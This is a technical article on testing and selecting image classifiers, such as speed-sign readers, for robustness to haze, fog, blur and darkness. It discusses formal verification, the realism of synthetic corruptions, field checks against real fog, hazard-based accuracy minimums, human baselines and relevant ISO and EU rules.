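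Another solution is to enclose the curve between two straight lines. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, did this for rotation, scaling, and changes in brightness and contrast. In one example, they calculated a pixel's value at five angles as a picture rotated by an angle φ of up to 45°, and fitted a line below those points, 1.07 − 0.9φ (with φ in radians). They then found that the line could be too high by at most 0.10 between the points, so they lowered it to 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is never above the curve in that range. For a CIFAR-10 network with 45,216 neurons, they proved that the answer stayed right for 87.8% of the correctly classified pictures under rotations of up to 10°. An older method with looser bounds could prove this for only 28.4%.

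Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended this approach to camera movements around a flat object, such as a road sign or a runway. They tested a pilot-assistance classifier that detects whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of its test images for camera shifts of 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of 1°. Its developers hadn't trained it for robustness. For a set of traffic-sign networks, they could certify 0% of the images for rotations of up to 5° and for shifts of up to 1 m.

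The runway classifier may still be right about some of the 84% of images that lack a certificate for a 10 cm camera movement. An image may lack one because the solver ran out of time, or because the straight lines also enclosed pictures that no camera movement could produce. The solver ran out of time 178 times on the traffic signs. The certified share depends heavily on the size of the movement. For a network that reads handwritten digits, it fell from 76% for sideways turns of up to 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°.

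If a perturbation has no convenient formula, engineers can train a second network to imitate it, connect that network to the one being tested, and verify the two together. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for steering networks, using an image generator trained on pictures that included motion blur and brightness changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports proofs for a classifier under learned perturbations. When the perturbation slanted the picture at a strength of 0.1, the method certified 76 of 100 images within a 20-minute limit, but at 0.2 it certified 4. Such a proof covers only the pictures the generator can produce, which may not include everything a real camera would record.

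Preprocessing can also be an obstacle. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) concerns signals over time rather than images. No available tool could analyse the Python code that prepared the signals, so the researchers perturbed each signal many times, drew an envelope around the results and verified the network for everything inside it. The proof holds for the full system only if the envelope contains every signal the perturbation can produce. Cropping and simple resizing of images are easier to handle because they are linear and can be included in the equations.

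### How large a network can be

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent example of proofs against blur in an industrial product. The classifier is part of an airborne system from Elbit Systems that looks for new wildfires in infrared pictures. It takes in pictures of 25 by 25 pixels and has 92,481 parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with about 25 million in ResNet-50. A distant fire is almost a single point, which the sensor's optics spread over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and the amount of spread varies between sensors. The team trained a small network to imitate this blur, and tried to prove that the classifier would still detect the fire for every position within the central pixel, every amount of blur and every brightness in the expected ranges.

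They ran this check on 2,011 backgrounds, with a limit of four hours each. The solver proved 548 cases (27%), found a missed fire in 212 (11%) and ran out of time on the other 1,251 (62%). A simpler check varied only the brightness of the fire, to see whether a brighter fire could lower the classifier's confidence. The solver settled all 2,011 cases, averaging about four minutes each. The difference suggests that the number of things that vary can matter as much as the size of the network, which is encouraging for haze, where only ε varies.

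Solvers have handled much larger classifiers, but for other kinds of change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 verification tools. Its largest image classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and the tools had to check it against changes to individual pixel values. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest. None of the tasks the report describes involves haze or blur of the whole picture, so this result doesn't show how well the tool would do on a large classifier in fog. Most networks with published proofs against fog or blur are far smaller. The largest of the CARLA steering networks had 101,888 ReLUs.

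The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once, though the winner did so only once. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real devices round their calculations, which can change the answer when two labels have almost the same score. It would be sensible to confirm the most important proofs with a second tool.

### When a proof is worth its cost

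If a perturbation can produce only a limited number of pictures, the engineer can prove the classifier's accuracy on them by testing every one. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) does this for blurs that average a square of pixels. The square's width must be a whole number of pixels, so a 32-by-32-pixel picture has only 31 blurred versions.

Haze has more versions, but still a limited number if the system rounds every pixel value to one of 256 levels, as ordinary image files do. In white haze, a pixel that starts at level v takes 255 − v steps to reach white, and all pixels that start at the same level change together. Adding up the steps for every starting level shows that haze can turn one picture into at most 32,640 others, whatever the picture's size. Testing all of them for 4,110 speed signs would take about 134 million classifications per candidate, or about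 seven and a half hours at an assumed 5,000 pictures per second.

This exhaustive test works for a network of any size. It runs the actual software, so it accounts for rounding, and gamma encoding adds no difficulty. It becomes impractical when two strengths vary independently, because each original could then require hundreds of millions of pictures. Formal verification is more useful for such combinations if the network is small enough.

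Neither kind of proof makes the test set more representative. If the speed-sign pictures show only 137 signs, the margin of error from having so few could be far larger than any difference between proved and tested accuracy in Paterson's trials. Ordinary testing is therefore usually enough to rank the candidates, and the money for proofs of every candidate would probably be better spent on photographing more signs.

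A proof is more valuable for the one or two candidates that remain, when a single error could cause serious harm. The engineer might choose pictures of the signs that matter most and verify them over the range of haze allowed by the operational design domain (ODD). Testing should still come first, because finding a failure is much faster than completing a proof. In the wildfire study, the solver took an average of 44 seconds to find a missed fire and 2.2 hours to complete a proof. The engineer should also wait until the network is in its final, compressed form, because a proof applies only to the exact weights the solver checked.

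## Checking the curves against real conditions

Curves made with artificial haze can be used to rank the candidates and to predict each one's accuracy in real fog of a known density. The ranking may be right even when the predicted accuracies are wrong. If artificial haze is slightly too easy for every classifier, all the curves will be too high, but the best candidate may still rank first.

Where curves cross, though, the ranking of the classifiers depends on whether the artificial haze scale matches real fog. In the invented example, classifier A is better below a haze strength of 0.2 and B is better above it. Suppose artificial haze of 0.2 is only as hard as real fog of 0.1. The curves then cross at 0.1 in real fog, so B is better between 0.1 and 0.2, even though the original curves rank A higher there.

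### Putting the candidates in order

The most direct evidence on ranking comes from segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture as road, car, sky and so on. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They scored each model on Cityscapes pictures with ImageNet-C's 15 kinds of artificial damage, at the middle severity, and on ACDC, a set of driving pictures taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the models' scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they show no linear trend.

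| Artificial damage | Real pictures | Correlation | Pairs in the right order (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

The last column, which is not from the study, converts each correlation r into the chance that the artificial test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order. If the scores follow a bell curve, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, compared with 50% for random guessing.

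The reassuring overall figure would mislead someone buying a classifier for a foggy coast. A model's score in fog depends partly on its general quality and partly on how well it handles fog in particular. Averaging over 15 kinds of damage mostly cancels out a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, so the average is a decent guide to general quality. The buyer also needs to know the fog-specific part, and artificial fog ranked the models on that only a little better than chance.

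Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that laying a half-transparent picture of frost over a scene may affect a model much as real fog does. An engineer can't assume that a perturbation named "fog" is a good model of real fog.

Some of the weak results probably come from ImageNet-C's formulas. Its fog is a cloudy texture that ignores how far away things are, as Fauzan and Surya (2026) point out in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* Simulated haze that thickens with distance might give better results. ImageNet-C's brightness setting makes pictures lighter, which is the opposite of what night does. The artificial and real pictures also show different streets, so some of the mismatch may have nothing to do with weather, although the correlation for snow was still high.

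A shortlist is also harder to rank than a large collection of models. Correlations tend to be higher when the models differ widely in quality, because even a crude test can separate a poor model from an excellent one. An engineer usually has to choose between candidates that are only a few points apart.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a later benchmark from the same group, repeats the claim that artificial damage can stand in for real conditions. It covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, but tests only the segmentation models on real weather.

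Tests in artificial fog are especially likely to mislead if one of the candidates was trained on it. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, trained the same object detector on 270,000 driving pictures in three versions: clear, with artificial fog of 150 m visibility, and with a mixture of artificial fogs from 50 to 300 m. They tested the three resulting detectors in artificial fog and on 1,140 pictures of real fog. The scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect both missed objects and false alarms.

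| Training pictures | Artificial fog (150 m) | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Fog at 150 m | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Fog from 50 to 300 m | 0.319 | 0.059 |

The detector trained on clear pictures came last in artificial fog and first in real fog. Its lead there was tiny, and all three scores were very low, partly because the real pictures came from a different region. Better scores were possible on the real pictures, since a detector trained on about 800 of them scored 0.255 on others from the same set. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the benefit of training on artificial fog didn't carry over to real fog, but weak evidence that training on clear pictures is better.

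You can't tell whether artificial fog is good enough just by looking at it. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people their simulated fog beside an older simulation, and people chose the newer one as more realistic 93% of the time. Yet detectors trained first on either simulation and then on real fog had statistically indistinguishable scores.

### Getting the accuracy right

A high correlation doesn't show that the accuracy figures are right. Suppose three classifiers score 90%, 85% and 80% in artificial fog and 70%, 60% and 50% in real fog. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the artificial test overstates accuracy by 20 to 30 points. Agnihotri's group limit their conclusion to "relative analysis".

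Benchmark severities don't convert reliably to visibility in metres. Fauzan and Surya compared ImageNet-C's fog with fog that thickens with distance, matching the two by the contrast left in everyday photographs. Severities 1 to 5 corresponded to median visibilities of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m. These figures define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 2%; with a 5% threshold, the range is about 84 to 42 m. At any one severity, the equivalent visibility varied between pictures by a factor of six to eight, even after excluding the highest and lowest tenths.

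They also asked five small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to name an object in a box. The models stayed within 5 points of their clean accuracy in ImageNet-C's strongest fog, but in the distance-based fog their accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 m. An engineer who used only ImageNet-C would have missed this drop. Both fogs were artificial, and a program estimated the distances, so the figures in metres are approximate.

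A fog chamber allows a stricter test, because the fog consists of real droplets and instruments measure the visibility. Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, filmed 100 pedestrians in a 30-metre chamber in France, both in clear air and in fog with a visibility of about 23 m. They then added simulated fog of the same visibility to the clear pictures, using Koschmieder's law and the measured distance to each object, and ran YOLOv3, an older object detector, on all three sets of pictures.

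In Segonne and Duthon's results, the detector scored 0.65 in clear air, 0.56 in chamber fog and 0.50 or 0.51 in artificial fog, depending on how they set the visibility. The artificial fog lowered the score by 0.14 or 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the chamber fog. The simulation therefore overstated the effect of the fog by more than half, even though the score it produced was only about 10% too low.

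They suspect the simulation used the wrong brightness for the fog, which they estimated from the brightest tenth of each picture's pixels. This error made the artificial fog too hard, whereas ignoring gamma encoding makes it too easy. An engineer therefore can't assume that an unchecked curve is a cautious estimate.

The detector scored 0.50 when the chamber's visibility was 19 to 21 m and 0.64 when it was 24 to 26 m, so misreading the visibility by a few metres in fog this dense could cause as large an error as the simulation did.

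### Two people out of 759

The drone study by Vinaykumar and Kamasani shows how a real-world check can appear to confirm an artificial test while providing little evidence. They tied the levels of almost every perturbation to a measurable property of the picture, such as contrast for smoke and average brightness for darkness, and used a program to check on 20 pictures that each measure changed steadily from level to level. They also set each detector's confidence threshold on clean pictures and kept it for every condition, since a search team can't retune its detector during a flight.

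At the darkest setting, which left about 4.5% of the original light, all three detectors found nobody in either set of pictures. The fixed thresholds did not cause this failure, because a score that takes every threshold into account was also 0.010 or lower.

In a further test, one of the detectors found 2 of the 759 people in 300 real drone pictures taken at dusk or at night. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the detector had trained on staged rescue scenes and the real pictures showed lit city streets. There was no daytime test on similar city pictures, so the detector might have done badly there in any light.

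Vinaykumar and Kamasani then trained the detectors further on the two milder levels of darkness. At the strongest level, which they had left out of the training, the same detector found 19% of people. At that rate it would have found about 143 of the 759 people in the real pictures, but it found 4. The artificial darkness may have been a poor model of night, or the city scenes may have been the main obstacle. They say a daytime comparison would distinguish between these explanations, and list it as the first check to add.

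A field check is more informative in moderate conditions, where the curve predicts accuracy well below its value on clean images and well above its floor. Almost any serious problem can push accuracy to the floor, so a match between the curve and field results there is weak evidence that the perturbation is realistic.

### Better imitations

Some researchers are trying to make artificial weather more realistic. Hasan and Peng, who tested crowd-counting networks, adjusted their artificial rain and snow until certain measures of appearance fell within the range found in real bad-weather pictures. They note that this doesn't show whether the networks would rank the same way in real bad weather. *A Comparative Review of the SWEET Simulator* (2024) checks a more detailed fog simulator against others, but in a simple scene with one light source, which is much less complex than a busy street.

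Another approach compares pictures that differ only in the weather. Ghalan and colleagues turned to paired clear and foggy renders after finding that a fog formula matched the simulator's pixels fairly well (R² = 0.848) but made their steering network react far too strongly. Real pairs are hard to get. ACDC includes a clear view of each bad-weather scene, but from a separate drive, so the camera position and the traffic change too. Rendered pairs avoid this, though they are only as realistic as the simulator's fog.

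Fog chambers supply real droplets on demand. Cerema, which runs the French chamber, can control both the visibility and the size of the drops. A chamber can also simulate a road longer than itself, because haze strength depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility. Haze strength is 0.90 for a sign 18 m away in 23 m visibility, and the same for a sign 117 m away in 150 m visibility. Printing the nearer sign at 1/6.5 of its normal size would make it look as small as the distant one. The lighting in a chamber differs from daylight in open fog, so some outdoor pictures are still necessary.

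Artificial rain needs a similar check. *Rain Validation* describes tests at 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour using a disdrometer, which measures the size and speed of raindrops, followed by outdoor measurements to see whether natural rain is similar.

Darkness and camera faults are much easier to produce for real. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, showed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the room lights on or off and with many combinations of camera settings. This gave 202,000 photographs for testing image classifiers. The photographs can include the blur and noise of real low-light pictures, which darkening a picture doesn't add. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) extends the idea to objects that, like road signs, don't emit light, with 192,000 photographs under six kinds of lighting.

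Tests of traffic-sign classifiers in real fog are hard to find. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, for example, used artificial snow and rain. An engineer choosing a sign classifier will probably have to collect some real pictures.

### A field check

The check needs far fewer pictures than the curve itself, because it only has to show whether the curve is roughly right.

1. **Collect pairs.** Photograph the same signs in fog and in clear weather, from the same distance, with the camera the system will use. Take each label from the clear picture, so that signs nobody can read in the fog stay in the sample.
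2. **Estimate the strength** of the fog in each picture.
3. **Make an artificial copy.** Add haze of that strength to each clear picture.
4. **Run every candidate** on the clear, artificial and real pictures, in its final compressed form and with its confidence threshold fixed.
5. **Plot the results.** Group the real pictures into bands of strength and mark the accuracy in each band on the candidate's curve, with its margin of error.

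As with the test set, variety matters more than the number of pictures. In the chamber study, 15 different pedestrians were enough to bring the typical variation in the score below 10%, and one picture per second worked about as well as 19 per second. The pictures should also come from several foggy days, because pictures taken on one morning all share the same fog, however many signs they show.

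If a visibility sensor is nearby, the engineer can convert its reading to a strength, using the distance to the sign. Otherwise, the engineer can estimate the strength from the picture. In the haze formula, a black pixel (x = 0) becomes ε times the haze colour. After undoing the gamma encoding, the engineer can therefore estimate the strength by dividing the brightness of a black part of the sign by the brightness of the fog at the horizon. If these are 0.24 and 0.60, the strength is about 0.4. The camera's exposure affects both values equally, so it cancels out. Black paint reflects a little light, which makes the estimate slightly too high. *Image based fog density estimation* (2025) describes an automatic method and applies it to pictures from traffic cameras.

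In an invented example, a candidate classifies 82 of 100 signs correctly in artificial haze and 72 in real fog of the same strength. It gets 12 signs right only in the artificial haze and 2 right only in the real fog. A fair coin tossed 14 times gives a split at least that uneven about 1.3% of the time, so the artificial haze is probably too easy. Comparing the same signs in both conditions reveals this difference. The 72% accuracy alone has a margin of about ±9 points, which would just include 80%.

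What the engineer does next depends on the pattern:

- **Accuracy is already too low on the clear pictures.** The new camera, place or signs differ from the test set in some way other than fog. The engineer should fix the test set before judging the haze.
- **The real points lie on the curve, within their margins.** The engineer can keep the curve for the strengths that the sample covers.
- **The real points have moved sideways, by the same amount for every candidate.** The scale is wrong, and the engineer can relabel it. If real fog of 0.2 has the same effect as artificial haze of 0.3, the point at 0.3 on the curve belongs at 0.2.
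- **The sideways shift is largest in thin fog.** The code has probably ignored gamma encoding. For black and white parts of a sign, real fog of 0.1 then matches artificial haze of 0.35, and real fog of 0.6 matches 0.79. The engineer should correct the encoding and measure the curves again.
- **The candidates need clearly different shifts, or change places.** The artificial haze leaves out something that affects some candidates more than others. No single change of scale can fix that, so the engineer should discard the curves for this condition.

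Anyone who rescales a curve should test it again with pictures from foggy days not used in the rescaling, because a correction fitted to a few pictures tends to suit those pictures better than new ones.

A small sample can reveal only large changes in the ranking. If two candidates disagree on 20 of the 100 signs, the split has to be at least 15 to 5, a lead of 10 percentage points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the candidates are closer than this and the artificial curve has failed the check, the engineer needs more real pictures, perhaps from a fog chamber. Until then, it is safer to leave that density of fog out of the operational design domain (ODD).

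## Setting the minimum a candidate must meet

The best of several candidates may still be too inaccurate to use, so the engineer needs a minimum that every candidate must meet. It is best to set this minimum before measuring any accuracy curves, because an engineer who has seen the curves may be tempted to set it just below the favourite's results. The minimum can come from a hazard analysis of the whole system or from how well people do the same task. Standards and laws also cover robustness, but they mostly let the developer choose the minimum.

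### Working back from a tolerable hazard

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, work back from possible accidents to the classifier's requirements. They start with a hazard and operability study, the guide-word method behind the CV-HAZOP checklist, to identify how the system could become dangerous. They link each cause to its consequences through a chain of events, then join the chains into a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to an accident. Once someone sets a tolerable probability for the accident, the engineer can calculate how often each component can be allowed to fail.

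In this invented example, the hazard is that the delivery van mistakes a sign for a higher limit and speeds. The company will tolerate this once in 100,000 signs. The van also checks each reading against a digital map, which lacks the current limit for 1% of signs. The van speeds only if the classifier reads a sign too high and the map lacks the current limit, so the classifier can read at most 1 sign in 1,000 too high (0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001). If half of its mistakes are too high and half too low, it can misread at most 1 sign in 500, or 0.2%.

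Multiplying the two rates assumes the failures are unrelated, but a temporary sign at roadworks is likely to be missing from the map and may also be dirty or crooked. The example also assumes low readings are harmless, which isn't true if the van brakes hard in front of a lorry. Dong and colleagues make a similar distinction for traffic lights, where reading red as green is safety-critical and the opposite mistake mainly affects performance.

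An error limit of 0.2% is hard to demonstrate. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n independent signs, the engineer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating a rate below 0.2% would therefore take about 1,500 signs without a mistake. If DeepCert's test set shows only 137 signs, it could at best demonstrate an error rate below about 2.2%.

The engineer should limit the error rate at every strength of each viewing condition that the operational design domain (ODD) allows, as well as on average. At Vága airport, visibility was below 150 m in 0.049% of half-hours. If the same share of sign readings took place in such fog, a classifier that misread all of them would use up only about a quarter of an average error allowance of 0.2%.

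### Three frames of the same sign

The fault tree gives a limit per sign, but an accuracy-degradation curve shows accuracy per image. Suppose the van photographs each sign three times and takes a majority vote. The vote fails if the classifier gets at least two images wrong. If errors are independent and the error rate is 5% per image, the vote fails for 0.7% of signs (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). By the same formula, a limit of 0.2% per sign would allow an error rate of 2.6% per image, which means a minimum accuracy of 97.4%.

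Dong and colleagues' definition of reliability also assumes that successive inputs are independent. Frames of one sign in fog are not independent, because the same fog affects all of them. Suppose the 5% is an average of 1% in clear air and 41% in fog, with a tenth of readings in fog. Voting nearly eliminates the errors in clear air, but in fog it only reduces them from 41% to 37%. The overall error rate is then 3.7%, about five times the 0.7% calculated by assuming independence. In fog thick enough to push the error rate above 50%, voting increases it further.

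The vote can also give too much weight to bad images. In 150 m visibility, a sign has a haze strength of 0.70 at 60 m, 0.55 at 40 m and 0.33 at 20 m. Classifier B from the earlier invented example would misread 34%, 28% and 19% of signs at these distances. If the errors were independent, a vote over the three frames would fail 18% of the time, hardly better than the 19% for the last frame alone. But suppose that whenever B misreads a sign, it has also misread that sign in every earlier frame. The vote then fails whenever the middle frame does, which is 28% of the time, and the van would do better to use only the last frame.

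The engineer can test the vote itself instead of guessing. To do this, they take three pictures from the same approach to a sign, add the right amount of haze for each distance, and plot the accuracy of the final answer against visibility.

Someone has to justify the tolerable rate of one in 100,000 assumed above. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use. British law often requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a classifier that meets the minimum may not be good enough if a safer one costs little more. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues think that comparison with average human performance is a promising approach for many systems that use machine learning.

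### What people can still recognise

Hu and colleagues turned the comparison with people into a test for classifiers. They recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, to judge whether photographs contained a car. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise to limit further processing by the brain.

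For each of eight perturbations, the team used 1,000 pairs of photographs, each an original and an altered copy. Five people judged every picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. This produced 80,000 answers. Half were for the originals, which the team needed because people also make mistakes on clean pictures at this speed. The team then grouped the pairs by visual change (Δv), smoothed the results, and used a statistical test to find where people did significantly worse.

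| Perturbation | Accuracy holds up to Δv | Answers stay the same up to Δv |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

As contrast varied, people's answers began to change at 0.28, but their accuracy held steady up to 0.77. This can happen if about as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

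Each column gives the range for one of two requirements:

- **Correctness-preservation:** within the range in the first column, the classifier must be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** within the range in the second column, the classifier must keep its original answer at least as often as it does under the very mildest changes. The comparison is with mild changes because any classifier agrees with itself completely on the originals.

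Hu and colleagues illustrate both requirements with three photographs and six brightened copies. ResNet50 classified a third of the originals and a third of the copies correctly, so it met the first. It kept its answer on the three mildest copies but on only five of the six overall, so it failed the second.

The two requirements can also give different results on real test sets. Under JPEG compression, one network trained on CIFAR-10 had, among seven networks, the second-smallest loss of accuracy but the largest loss of consistency.

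### Who has to prove what

For the full check under Gaussian noise, Hu and colleagues ran ResNet50 on 200 random batches of 50 pictures. Its accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on noisy copies with a Δv of up to 0.91, a loss of 0.0045. The standard deviation of this loss was 0.0061. A classifier passes only if the top of a one-sided 95% confidence range for the loss is zero or less. For ResNet50, the top of the range is:

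0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

This is above 0, so ResNet50 fails. It also fails on prediction-preservation, where the same sum gives 0.0085.

The rule rejects a classifier unless the data prove it robust. Subtracting 1.645 × 0.0061 instead of adding it gives −0.0055, so the same data don't prove that noise harms ResNet50 either. A rule that presumed the network robust until proved otherwise would have passed it.

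A classifier for a safety-critical system should have to prove that it tolerates noise, but requiring it to prove no loss of accuracy is too strict. With this much scatter, it would have to score one percentage point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, and ResNet50 could gain at most 0.47 points over its clean score. Larger batches would reduce the scatter, but a classifier unaffected by noise would still usually fail, because its measured loss has to be clearly below zero. A more practical rule is to set a tolerable loss in advance, say 2 points, and pass any classifier whose range of estimated loss ends below it. ResNet50 would pass, because its range ends at 1.45 points.

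People's tolerated range, by contrast, ends only where the experiment could show that they did worse, so any drop too small to detect counted in their favor. A smaller experiment could have detected only larger drops, and would probably have given people a wider range.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested passed with 95% confidence, which they attributed to training that didn't cover such large changes. But the measured loss of accuracy ranged from 0.11 points for one network under Gaussian noise to 8.0 points for another under changes of contrast, so the size of the loss is more useful to an engineer than whether a network passed.

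### Are people the right standard?

Hu and colleagues showed photographs to online workers only briefly, to make the comparison with a network fair, but a driver usually has a few seconds and sees the sign grow larger. This suggests drivers could tolerate more haze than the experiment would show. But telling a 30 from an 80 takes finer detail than spotting a car, so the range for signs could be narrower.

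Hu and colleagues say that their figures apply only to one task, one kind of picture and one perturbation at a time. For example, the limit for JPEG compression was 0.94 on ordinary photographs and 0.60 on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10. An engineer choosing a sign classifier would need to repeat the experiment with signs, preferably shown to drivers and for longer. The viewing needn't take long, since the 5,000 answers about altered pictures for each perturbation took 1,000 seconds of viewing time in total.

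Requiring a classifier only to match people may also be too lax. The requirements stop at the point where people begin to fail. Beyond it, a driver who can't read a speed limit sign can slow down, but a classifier may report the wrong limit with high confidence. The correctness requirement also measures only the change in accuracy, so ResNet50 could meet it with a third of its answers right. Because the requirement averages over the whole range of conditions, good results on mild changes can hide a steep drop in accuracy near the severe end.

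In other cases the requirement is too strict. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 99.5% to 99.4% fails, even if it is more accurate than people at every strength. Comparing the two accuracies at each strength, using human curves like the ones Shen and colleagues measured, would avoid this problem, but it would not show whether human accuracy is good enough. Dong and colleagues note that some targets for self-driving cars are set at a hundred times the safety of human drivers.

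### What standards and laws ask for

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a classifier that misreads signs in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, extends both. Its introduction says it is "not possible" to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Developers must instead build a safety argument for each project and take the hazard analysis from work on the whole vehicle.

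ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. In October it registered a project for ISO 8800-2, a full International Standard with general requirements for AI safety in vehicles.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. ISO/IEC (2021) gives an overview of the methods in part 1, and ISO/IEC (2023) covers formal verification in part 2. Part 3, on statistical methods, is the closest to accuracy-degradation curves, but it is still a draft. The vote on the draft closed in ISO/IEC's process on 28 April 2026. The text by ISO/IEC (2025) asks developers to:

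- describe the perturbations they expect and how strong these will be, with reasons;
- choose and justify a threshold before the test;
- measure the drop in performance for each perturbation where possible, and for meaningful combinations;
- check the network again if deployment changes its numerical precision;
- keep collecting data in use, and apply the same thresholds to it.

Under the draft, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold that the developer chooses. Like correctness-preservation, this test favours a poor classifier whose accuracy barely changes. A classifier that falls from 70% to 69% accuracy would pass a 3-point limit, while one that falls from 99% to 95% would fail. The engineer should therefore set a minimum accuracy as well as a limit on the drop.

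In aviation, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) to individual AI components. According to Dario and colleagues, the guidance recommends training data that represents the ODD and stresses the need to detect inputs unlike the training data, neither of which sets a minimum accuracy.

The EU's AI Act is legally binding but no more specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems the Act classes as high-risk must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout their lives, and suppliers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The wording at artificialintelligenceact.eu contains no figure, but requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under separate EU approval laws, so Article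 15 won't apply to them directly.

These duties are not yet in force because an amending law, which the law firm Cooley dates to July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. European standards bodies are preparing standards on accuracy and robustness, both of which were at an early stage in late 2026. On its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the part on robustness.

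### Using a curve as evidence

Since no standard supplies the minimum, the engineer has to defend one in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Dong and colleagues build theirs from claims, arguments that support the claims, and evidence. For the van, a claim might be: "In haze of strength 0.3, the classifier reads at least 95% of signs correctly." The curve is the main evidence for this claim, but it can't support the claim without others:

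| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tested strengths cover the haze that the ODD allows | Visibility limits and distances to signs |
| The test signs resemble those on the route | Counts of each type of sign |
| Artificial haze is about as hard as real fog | A field check with real pictures |
| The tested network is the installed one | Tests of the compressed version |

The lower end of the margin of error should meet the minimum, not just the curve itself. Suppose a classifier scores 97% at this strength. If the test used 450 independent signs, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is above about 95.7%, which meets the minimum. With only 137 signs, the same score gives a lower limit of about 94.6%, which is too low.

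If no candidate meets the minimum, the engineer can retrain the classifiers, add another safeguard to the fault tree, or narrow the ODD. The curve shows how far to narrow it. In the earlier invented example, classifier A's accuracy falls to 90% at a haze strength of 0.13. With a 90% minimum, and ignoring the margin of error, the van could use A in visibility down to about 1,050 m if it reads signs from 50 m away, or about 420 m if it reads them from 20 m away.

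## Choosing between classifiers whose curves cross

Among the classifiers that meet the minimum, one may be at least as accurate as the others at every strength within the operational design domain (ODD). That classifier is the best choice in any weather the ODD allows, so the engineer can choose it without an operating profile.

Crossing curves may be quite common among the classifiers on a shortlist, because their clean accuracies are usually only a point or two apart. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.99 between clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images across 13 models (1 would mean exactly the same order). A correlation that high leaves room for only one or two pairs of models to change places, and these would be neighbours in the ranking, as shortlisted classifiers usually are.

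### DeepCert's networks

Paterson and colleagues compared six speed-sign networks of three designs:

| Design | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small, ReLU units only | 1A: 81.6%, 1B: 84.7% |
| Large, ReLU units only | 2A: 86.8%, 2B: 86.6% |
| Convolutional (slides small filters across the picture) | 3A: 98.8%, 3B: 98.4% |

In haze, 3A was more accurate than 3B up to a strength of about 0.7, and 3B was more accurate beyond that. For a sign 50 m away, this crossing point corresponds to a visibility of about 125 m, or about 250 m after correcting for gamma encoding.

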